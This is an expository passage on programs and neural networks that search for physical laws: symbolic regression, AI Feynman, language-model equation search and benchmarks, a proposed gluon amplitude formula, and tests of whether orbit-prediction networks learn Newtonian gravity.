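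The difficulty comes when the program has to return to an exact formula. Take the three falling-stone measurements again. Suppose that at one place in the formula the program can blend only t and t × t × t, because the correct t × t would need a change elsewhere in the tree. With the constant fixed at 5, the best blend is

d = 5 × (0.745 × t + 0.255 × t × t × t).

The blend has a loss of only 2, but both formulas it was made from fit badly. If the program rounds the larger weight up to 1 and the smaller one down to 0, it gets d = 5 × t, with a loss of 333. Rounding the other way gives a loss of 2,833.

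Pitzer and Kronberger's penalty for stopping halfway is meant to prevent this. In their test, the program settled on definite operators quickly, but settling on definite variables was much harder because far more weights were involved.

*All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) avoids the choice of operator. It shows that the operator eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y), together with the number 1, can express all the functions on a scientific calculator. For example, eˣ is eml(x, 1), and ln x is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). The program then only has to choose what goes into each input. Gradient descent recovered some exact formulas this way, from trees up to four levels deep. *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) calls the depth and the recovery rates very limited.

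Using a single operator makes familiar formulas longer, as the logarithm shows, and the operator's slopes are uneven. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares trees that can all represent the target formulas but connect their inputs differently. The gradient for a weight is the product of the slopes along its path to the top of the tree. At an input of 2, the slope is 7.4 on the left-hand, exponential side and −0.5 on the right-hand, logarithmic side. A variable that passes mainly through left-hand inputs should therefore get a much stronger signal than one that passes through right-hand inputs, even though the tree can represent the formula either way.

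### Going round a barrier

Extra parameters can also open a new path. The program that was stuck at 7 could store its constant as the sum of two four-digit binary numbers. If it held 7 as 7 + 0, flipping the last digit of the second number would give 7 + 1 = 8. This doesn't remove every trap. From 3 + 3, a single flip gives a total of 4, 5, 10 or 14, and none of these is closer to 8 than 6 is. The change also raises the number of candidates from 16 to 256.

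The wide cluster in the perceptron is a proven case of the same effect. Having few examples per weight means having many weights per example, and Abbe, Li and Sly conclude that the surplus weights connect solutions in a way that an efficient algorithm can use. They leave open whether such clusters also matter in more general neural networks.

In the perceptron, this path is available only when the data are too few to identify the rule. The wide cluster exists only when there are few examples per weight, and an enormous number of wrong settings then fit the data as well as the teacher does. More examples rule out these wrong settings, but they also break up the cluster. The algorithms then have difficulty until there are about 1.5 examples per weight, when they can find the teacher.

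Someone who wants an equation also has to extract it from the larger model, if the model contains it. This is trivial for 7 + 1 but much harder for a network with millions of weights.

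## How well do programs that search for equations do?

Programs have rediscovered many known laws from data. But people often remove most of the difficulty before the search begins, for instance by choosing the variables or listing the terms the law may contain, so a high success rate doesn't by itself count against the search-space argument. For each success, we need to ask what made the law possible to find.

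### Recombining formulas

A genetic program starts with random formulas, then repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones and discards the worse. A *mutation* changes a symbol in a formula or replaces a branch of its tree with a random one. A *crossover* replaces a branch of one formula with a branch from another.

Crossover allows bigger steps than changing one symbol. In the stone problem, suppose the population contains 5 × t, with a loss of 333, and t × t, with a loss of 523. Replacing the t in the first formula with the second formula gives the correct rule, 5 × t × t, in one step.

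But the program has to keep t × t until then. The best straight line through the three points has a loss of only 5.6, and as the population fills with formulas like it, the program is likely to discard t × t. *AI Feynman* calls this a fundamental challenge for genetic methods. When a law combines its parts as a ratio, for example, each part may fit so badly alone that the program discards it. In the paper's tests, the commercial genetic program Eureqa failed on the relativistic rule for adding speeds, (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²). It did find the three-dimensional kinetic energy and the centre of mass, which the strict local search of Durasevic and colleagues never found.

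### Choosing terms from a list

*Sparse regression* doesn't move from formula to formula. The user lists the terms that might appear in the law, and the program works out how much of each to include. For the stones, the list could be 1, t and t × t, so the law must have the form d = a + b × t + c × t × t. The three measurements then give three equations:

- a + b + c = 5
- a + 2b + 4c = 20
- a + 3b + 9c = 45

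Their only solution is a = 0, b = 0 and c = 5. The program finds all the coefficients in a single calculation, so it avoids the straight line that trapped the step-by-step search. With more measurements than terms, it finds the coefficients with the lowest squared error. This error is a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck.

With noisy data, unnecessary terms get small coefficients instead of zeros. SINDy, the best-known program of this kind, deletes the terms with small coefficients, refits the rest and repeats until no more drop out. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it in 2016 to find laws of motion, so it fits the rate at which each variable changes. With three variables, a list of all products up to the fifth degree has 56 terms. There are 7 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose which of them to keep, but SINDy needs only a few rounds of fitting.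 It can still delete the wrong term if two terms vary in similar ways across the data.

The method depends heavily on the list. If the user of the stone program lists t × t × t instead of t × t, the program again fits all three measurements exactly, with

d = 0.83 × t × t × t + 9.17 × t − 5.

This formula predicts a fall of 920 metres in ten seconds, when the rule gives 500.

Fitting rates of change also requires very clean data. Suppose a camera records a position every hundredth of a second, with a typical error of one millimetre. An acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a typical error of 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of a falling stone. Smoothing the data helps but can hide quick changes.

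### A score with mechanics built in

In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson applied genetic programming to motion-tracking data from devices such as pendulums. They reported in *Science* that their program had found laws of mechanics "without any prior knowledge about physics".

The program looked for conserved quantities, formulas such as the total energy whose value stays the same as the system moves. Schmidt and Lipson checked whether a formula implied the right relation between the rates at which two measured variables changed. Checking only that the value stayed the same would not work, because a constant such as "7" would also pass.

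Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the published score for systems with more than two variables is completely flat. For a candidate f and two measured variables x and y, it uses the quantities

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

The first quantity is the rate at which f changes with y, allowing for the change in x that goes with it. The second is the same rate with x and y swapped. The score compares the ratio of the first to the second with the measured dx/dy. Multiplying the second quantity by dx/dy gives the first, so the ratio equals dx/dy for any f, and every formula gets a perfect score.

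Since the program did find laws, Hillar and Sommer think it probably used a different score. For a position x and its velocity v, the likely score rewards formulas that satisfy

(dv/dt)(∂f/∂v) + v(∂f/∂x) = 0.

When f is the total energy, this follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard form of the laws of mechanics. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the condition amounts to Newton's second law and can instead identify the *Lagrangian*, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The minus version works only when the kinetic energy has a simple form, which may be why Schmidt and Lipson's program found the energy of a double pendulum but not its Lagrangian. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the claim of no prior knowledge appears to be false. *Science* rejected the comment they submitted.

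Their criticism applies more to some systems than to others. With a single position and velocity, the equation with the plus sign requires only that f stay constant over time, which is true of any conserved quantity whatever the laws of motion are. With several positions it requires more. For example, the angular momentum of a planet on an elliptical orbit is constant but fails the test. In such systems the score leads the search to the energy in particular, because its designers built in a relation from mechanics.

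### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman (2020), looks for properties that many physical laws share and uses them to make the problem smaller.

1. Use the physical units to combine the variables into ratios without units, which usually leaves fewer of them.
2. Try to fit a polynomial of degree four or less.
3. Try all short formulas in order of length.
4. If that fails, train a neural network on the data, so that it can estimate the result at points nobody measured.
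5. Use the network to test for symmetries. If adding the same amount to two variables never changes the result, only their difference matters, and one new variable can replace both.
6. Test whether the function splits into two parts with no variables in common.
7. Start again from step 1 on each smaller problem.

Step 6 tests whether f(x, y) is a product of a function of x and a function of y. If it is, then f(x, y) = f(x, 3) × f(2, y) ÷ f(2, 3). Any other fixed values would work as well as 2 and 3. For example, if f(x, y) = x²y, the right-hand side is 3x² × 4y ÷ 12, which equals x²y.

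Splitting a formula into parts greatly reduces the number of candidates a program has to search. With four kinds of operation and three leaf symbols, there are 3.1 × 10¹⁵ formulas that use ten operations. If the formula is a product of two parts, one with five operations and the other with four, a program can search for them separately, among 31 million candidates for the first and 0.9 million for the second.

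Udrescu and Tegmark illustrate the method with the gravitational force between two bodies, which depends on nine variables: the constant G, two masses and six coordinates. The program uses the units to reduce these to six ratios, and then uses two symmetries to reduce the six to four. It then splits the function into a part that depends on the masses and a part that depends on the positions. A polynomial fits the first part, and another fits the reciprocal of the second.

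Udrescu and Tegmark compared AI Feynman with Eureqa on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, allowing two hours per equation. AI Feynman found all 100 and Eureqa found 71. They had tuned AI Feynman on these equations, so a fairer test is the set of 20 harder ones they chose after fixing its settings. AI Feynman solved 90% of those and Eureqa 15%. Knowing the variables' units helped AI Feynman, but it still found 93 of the first 100 equations without them.

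AI Feynman mostly avoids the problem in premise 4, much as Gaussian elimination does for the lamp. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that each time the program removes a variable, it almost certainly gets closer to the answer, whereas a genetic program that finds a more accurate formula may be no closer to the right one. AI Feynman's neural network learns by gradient descent, but it only fills in missing values.

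The program still had a lot of help. The data tables contained exactly the variables in each law, and the main tests used data without noise. Most of the equations needed only ten data points, but the law of gravity needed a million. That is far more than it takes to single out the formula, but the network needed them to become accurate enough for the symmetry tests. The program could also recover this law only when errors were no larger than one part in 100,000.

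Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, notes that the program also received the units of G, whereas Newton had to introduce that constant himself and never analysed a million measurements. He considers the search for symmetries the best idea in the work, but points out that someone has to decide which symmetries to look for. Laws in biology may have none of the symmetries that physicists expect.

### Letting a language model make the proposals

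In newer programs, a language model suggests the formulas. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes LLM-SR, which writes each candidate equation as a short computer program. The language model proposes the equation's form, using what it has learned about the science, and an ordinary optimiser fits the constants. LLM-SR then scores the result on the data and uses the better candidates to prompt the model for new ones.

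Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the same loop to look for algorithms and mathematical constructions. FunSearch evolves one function inside a program that people have written, while AlphaEvolve can change larger pieces of code. A scorer runs every new version and grades the result, for example by counting the boxes a packing rule needs. Both systems therefore need problems whose answers a computer can grade, preferably with partial credit.

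The model mainly contributes knowledge from its training text. If it is told that the data describe bacteria growing on a nutrient, it may quickly suggest v × s / (K + s), a standard formula for growth that levels off as the nutrient concentration s rises. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Alex Lupsasca was stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, and that ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes, apart from a typo. It used an identity that Lupsasca didn't know, from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s.

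### Keeping remembered formulas out of the test

*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that language models have probably seen the Feynman equations in training and could reproduce them without using the data. This makes it hard to measure how well a program that uses a language model searches for equations.

LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems, is designed to prevent this in two ways. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), 111 of the problems are transformed versions of known laws, and the other 128 combine familiar terms with invented but plausible ones. For example, a transformed version of the kinetic energy law could give the speed in terms of the energy and the mass. GPT-4o judges whether a proposed formula is equivalent to the correct one. Its verdicts matched human judges' on 94.6%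 of a sample of 130 problems.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that the best systems in the original LLM-SRBench tests found only a minority of the equations exactly. *MOT-SR* (2026) reports that a newer program using small language models reached 86.1% accuracy on the 36 invented chemistry problems. The two results may not be comparable, because LLM-SRBench grades numerical accuracy separately from the form of the equation, and a slightly wrong equation can still score well on numerical accuracy.

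NewtonBench uses 108 altered versions of 12 well-known laws and lets the program choose up to 200 experiments. A model can't recite the answer, but it can start from the original law and look for the change. This tests local search from a good starting point, which is easier than finding an unfamiliar law. Transformed problems have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises the variables can recall the usual law and rearrange it.

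### Systems that no textbook describes

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, went further and had a computer invent the laws. Their benchmark contains 80 simulated systems, such as two populations that compete through hidden food supplies. The generator creates the equations from private random seeds and, for 12 of the 20 types of system, rejects anything that matches one of 300 named laws. Matches are rare, about one in 20,000 in the two types for which the paper reports a rate.

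A language model receives a short description of a system and a budget for experiments. It chooses the experiments, writes candidate models in a small modelling language and gets back the best-fitting constants. It is not told how many hidden quantities there are, and some of the measured signals are meaningless. Its final model must predict experiments it has never seen, including ones with unfamiliar interventions and ones that run much longer. For systems without randomness, the average error must be less than a tenth of the system's own variation.

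Of the nine current models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the others solved between 17 and 24 each. The table compares the top two with nine conventional methods, including versions of SINDy, a genetic program and neural networks. A system counts as solved by the conventional methods if at least one of them solved it.

| Kind of system | Systems | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Conventional methods together |
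|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing over time | 48 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Static or causal | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Random processes | 16 | 9 | 7 | not tested |

The conventional methods couldn't choose their own experiments, but they received the ones GPT-6 Astra had chosen. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra when they only had to relate inputs to outputs, but much worse when they had to model how a system changes.

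In most of the failed attempts, the model had collected good enough data but did not find the right equations. For each of the 490 failures, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown constants, to the data the model had collected. The fitted equations passed the tests in 268 cases (55%). In another 180 they passed only if the fitting started from the true constants, and in 42 the data were insufficient. The 180 cases resemble the narrow basins that Wang and colleagues found, since a model might have proposed exactly the right equations but dropped them because they fitted badly.

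Lowering the loss also led some searches to worse equations. In one ecology system, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its equations and reduced the error on its own data by 76%, while the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revision had removed a term that kept one population stable, so that population could now grow without limit, but only from sizes that the affected experiments never reached.

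In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues could compare the two models' losses on the same data in 48 of these attempts, and the final model had the lower loss in 35. Those 35 look like the result of a deceptive surface, but they don't show that lowering the loss usually leads to worse predictions, because all 48 were chosen because the final model was worse. Only 7 of all 720 attempts went from a passing model to a failing one.

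A model can also pass without being the true law. Of the 230 models that passed, 224 had different terms from the true equations and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. GPT-6 Astra passed one ecology test with a model that was wrong about which population used up which resource. The predictions of these models are approximately correct, but the models are sometimes wrong about what exists. Passing the test is easier than finding the one correct equation because many candidates count as correct.

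The setup also helped the models. The modelling language could always express the true equations, its vocabulary of functions was small, and the budget always allowed for enough data.

### Is a language model's proposal a small step?

Like local search, these programs keep some current candidates and use the loss to decide which to build on. But a language model can replace an entire formula at once. Liu and colleagues count anything a model produces from a candidate as that candidate's neighbour, so even a complete rewrite is a single step. Almost any such search is local by this definition, so we can't use it to tell whether the search needs a loss that falls gradually towards the correct formula.

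How often the model proposes the right form matters more. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, it will find the answer after about a thousand proposals, even on a completely flat surface and however many other formulas exist. Singling out one of 3.1 × 10¹⁵ formulas takes 52 bits of information. The thousand trials supply about 10 of these bits, and the other 42 come from whatever made the model favour that form, such as its training text or the description of the problem.

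If the language model would propose the right form only once in 10¹² attempts, guessing is hopeless and the loss has to guide the search through intermediate candidates, so Premise 4 matters again. Using a language model therefore weakens the search-space argument much more for laws built from familiar parts than for other laws.

To test how much a familiar mechanism helps, Ji and colleagues gave models a correct program for one system and then a second system that shared one mechanism with it. These models solved the second system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for models without a correct program. When the researchers replaced the shared mechanism with another, the models succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts with the correct program and 1 of 64 without one. So the improvement came from the familiar mechanism, though most attempts failed even when the systems shared it.

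### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 a language model proposed a formula that physicists had looked for and not found. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of particles scattering in a certain way from a number called an *amplitude*. A gluon's spin has two possible orientations, called positive and negative helicity. Textbook arguments give zero for the simplest contribution to the amplitude when one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity.

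Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the textbook argument fails when the momenta line up in a special way they call half-collinear. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so nobody can observe it directly. For general momenta the amplitudes are still zero, as *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) also derives.

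The physicists had worked out the half-collinear amplitudes by hand for three to six gluons. The expressions have 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. They became products of 1, 2, 3 and 4 factors, and from this pattern the model guessed a formula for any number n of gluons:

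amplitude = ½(s₂ + r₂) × ½(s₃ + r₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₁).

Each s and r is +1 or −1, depending on the directions of certain momenta, so every factor is −1, 0 or 1. (The formula leaves out some standard factors that physicists already knew.)

The model was searching for a short expression that matched four exact results. There was no noise and nothing to fit, and the physicists had already chosen the variables and the special case. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, stresses that the idea to look at half-collinear momenta came from the physicists and earlier work, not from the model. Neither OpenAI nor the paper describes what the model tried before it found the formula, so we can't tell whether it found it by gradual improvement.

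Matching four cases doesn't prove a formula for every n. An internal OpenAI model spent about 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof. The physicists then checked by hand that the formula satisfies the *Berends–Giele recursion*, a standard method for building large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also confirmed that it meets several conditions required of any such amplitude, including a rule for what happens when one gluon's energy approaches zero. The Harvard Gazette reports that breaking down the solution, checking the calculations and writing the paper took a week.

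The physicists had given the problem to an earlier version of ChatGPT the previous spring, and it failed. The correct formula and the ways of checking it were the same both times. If they posed the problem in much the same way, the later model succeeded because it made better proposals.

The same approach has since worked for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) gives a five-particle amplitude that has 44 terms when written out in full but reduces to a product of three short factors in a special case.

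In both cases the formula follows from a theory that physicists already had, so they could prove it correct without an experiment. Someone proposing a replacement for that theory could not prove the new theory this way, and would have to judge it by its fit to the data and whatever else counts in a theory's favour.

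## Does a network trained to predict end up with the law?

A program that searches for equations returns a formula that people can read, while a neural network trained on the same data gives only predictions and a list of weights, often millions of them. Many different settings of the weights predict equally well, so training can bring the loss close to zero without finding the law behind the data. Planetary orbits are the clearest test case.

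### Three ways to predict an orbit

Suppose a network receives a planet's positions at regular intervals and has to predict the next one. It could do this in at least three ways.

- *Newton's way.* If the interval Δt is short, the next position is about 2 × current − previous + a × Δt². Here 2 × current − previous continues the motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration towards the star, which falls with the square of the distance.
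- *Kepler's way.* Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.
- *Copying.* The network can find a similar stretch of orbit in its training data and repeat what came next.

All three can be very accurate, so the loss is nearly the same for each. For one planet and one star, Kepler's way is exact, because Newton's law makes the orbit an ellipse. The difference appears only in other problems. Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, and it applies to three stars circling one another, where fitting an ellipse doesn't help.

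This obstacle differs from both versions of premise 4. Minimising the loss leads to accurate predictions, as it should, but it doesn't determine which method the network uses to make them.

### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse.

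The network made very accurate predictions for new solar systems. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet hasn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### How the inductive bias probe works

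When data are limited, many functions fit them, and every learner favours some of these over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the *state*, the numbers that determine how the system moves. For a planet and its star, these are the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Their test for this bias has five steps.

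1. Create 100 small data sets, each with 100 examples. The output in each data set is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
2. *Fine-tune* a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means training it a little further on the new task.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits x and y, calculate how similar the copies' outputs are:

   I(x, y) = − average over data sets D of (m_D(x) − m_D(y))²,

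   where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D.
5. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

The probe checks whether the network treats two orbits alike when the oracle does. It doesn't mark individual answers right or wrong, since several functions of the state may fit the same 100 examples. The orbit network did poorly, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

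### Five formulas for gravity

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the regression on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they call galaxies. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

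| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | both masses and distance |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | star's mass and distance |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | planet's mass |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | planet's mass |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | planet's mass and distance |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | star's mass |

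Only two of the five formulas contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it started from the oracle's predictions, so the regression program did not cause the failure.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a regression program will return a different formula each time if no short formula fits. Several of the formulas look like fits to noise. In the simulation, planets have between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the Galaxy 2 formula equals 0.5403 for every planet, and the Galaxy 3 formula rises and falls many times between planets of nearly equal mass.

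The oracle also had an advantage because it received the planet's mass, m₁, directly. The network could infer almost nothing about m₁ from the recorded positions, although the force is proportional to it. A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for the missing information by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

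Missing information about the masses can't explain the whole failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions. The regression then gave m₁ / e^r, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

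Three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did badly too. They received a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told the values were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the claim to what AI models have done so far, not what they are capable of.

### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

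Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on two simpler problems in which the state takes a limited number of values. In the lattice problem, a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays. The network receives only the list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the walker in position 2, so a network that uses the state should treat them alike.

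Here each small data set assigns 0 or 1 at random to every state, and the network gets two scores. The first measures how consistently its fine-tuned copies give the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. The second measures how well they separate sequences that end in different states. A perfect network scores 1 on both, and an uninformative one scores 0. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

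The other problem was the board game Othello, in which the network is given the moves but never the board. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9% of the time, yet its two scores were only 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training to predict moves had not improved either score.

Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the network was more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had wrong tiles but still allowed the right set of legal moves. We should expect this if training keeps the distinctions that affect the next prediction and neglects others.

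Even so, training on moves did give the network useful information about the board. In a separate test, networks had to identify which colour had more tiles. The transformer trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, and one that learned the task from scratch was right 75.4% of the time. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has no information about the state.

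### Getting Kepler or Newton by changing the window

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit network's failure and changed three features of the training.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word in a language model. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two, and the network has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit for predicting a bin's position from its internal representation had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that can't recover distances accurately can't calculate a force that depends on them.

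The bins are also so wide that three successive positions in the weekly data reveal almost nothing about the force, so the network needs a longer history. Each bin is 0.0143 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun. In a week, gravity moves the Earth about 0.0145 units away from a straight-line path, or roughly one bin, and moves Jupiter less than a twentieth of a bin.

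In a simpler test with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map of space follows

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to give an equally good map. They therefore used fewer bins, or removed them and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

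With ordinary numbers, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried. Vafa and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because they didn't add noise.

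These two changes still didn't produce Newton's method. The decisive change was shortening the window of past positions given to the network. Liu and colleagues tested what each network had learned with *linear probes*, which fit a weighted sum of the network's internal values to a chosen quantity. The table gives the R² of the best fit.

| Window | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
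| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Kepler's ellipses most precisely when the window was long, and Newton's forces when it was short. At intermediate lengths, it shifted gradually from one to the other.

The long window also gave better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. If each recorded position is off by about 0.1, in units where the planet is at distance 1 from the star, a straight-line extrapolation from two positions is off by about 0.22. Gravity moves the planet only 0.04 away from that line in one of their time steps. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. A designer who picked the window by prediction error alone would have picked the long one and ended up with a Keplerian model.

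Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because Newton's law, in small time steps, gives the next position from only the current and previous ones. They call this a minimal assumption, and physicists expect most laws to depend on the present state rather than a long history. But someone studying an unknown system may not know which quantities make up its state, or how many past measurements can replace the missing quantities.

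In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues convincingly explain why the original training was unlikely to produce forces, but they only partly answer the first paper. All their orbits go round a star of the same mass, so the networks could not learn how the force depends on mass. They also didn't use the inductive bias probe, so a network with a window of two might still extrapolate badly after fine-tuning on a few forces, even though a linear probe can read the force from it.

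### Reading the force without retraining

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. If the new dataset is small or lacks variety, fine-tuning may overwrite what the network had learned, so a bad result might show only that the fine-tuning went badly.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to test this objection. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its internal values. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the network. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, so the predicted force pointed in roughly the opposite direction.

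For the test that produced the five formulas, Vafa and colleagues drew star masses between half and five times the Sun's. Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, saying that every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass, but that describes the solar-system test, in which the only star is the Sun.

The replication strongly suggests that the network contains some information about forces, but that doesn't mean it contains Newton's law. The best formula that Internò and colleagues obtained from their probe was 0.1/r² plus a sine term that they regard as noise. The simplest candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance, whereas gravity weakens. The star's mass appears in the best formula only within the sine term, and neither formula contains the factor m₁m₂.

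The force should also be fairly easy to read from an accurate predictor's internal values, whatever method it uses. In the formula for Newton's way, a × Δt² is roughly the next position plus the previous one minus twice the current one. If a network's internal values contain those three positions, a linear probe can combine them to get the acceleration. The long-window networks of Liu and colleagues, which represented ellipses best, still gave an R² of about 0.9 for the force. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, so a network that worked in Kepler's way could have produced that correlation.

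A similar caution applies to *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which analyses a network trained on simulated positions and velocities. The frequencies in the network's internal values vary with orbit size to the power −1.4991, very close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But any network that predicts orbits accurately has to get their periods right.

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) show that a network can contain a quantity without using it. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the energy from its internal values almost perfectly. They then replaced the part of those values that encoded the energy with the corresponding part from a different swing. The prediction hardly changed, so the network was not using that part. They found the same for energy in a Kepler system, but didn't test the gravitational force.

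In another of their tests, a linear probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve networks. Six still relied on a misleading shortcut in the training data, and their accuracy dropped to 14% when the shortcut stopped working. The other six stayed at 100%.

So a linear probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and fine-tuning can destroy information that it has. The fine-tuning result matters more for handling new tasks from a few examples, while the linear probe matters more for extracting a law. But using a probe this way requires knowing what to look for, since Internò and colleagues needed the true forces to fit theirs. *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026) still cites the orbit experiment as evidence that models often fail to internalise real mechanisms. After the replication, it is safer to say that the network had much of the information needed to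 calculate forces but didn't generalise from it in line with Newton's law.

### A network that finds the exact rule

Training sometimes ends with an exact rule. The best-understood case is *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and researchers can train a network on 30% of them and test it on the rest.

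The network first memorises the training pairs, so it soon gets all of them right but fails on nearly all the others. If training continues for thousands more passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to almost 100%. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*, and it also appeared in some of the sparse-parity experiments.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding the numbers becomes adding the angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

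cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, the next-best answer scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores for five different values of k, and the correct answer stands out clearly.

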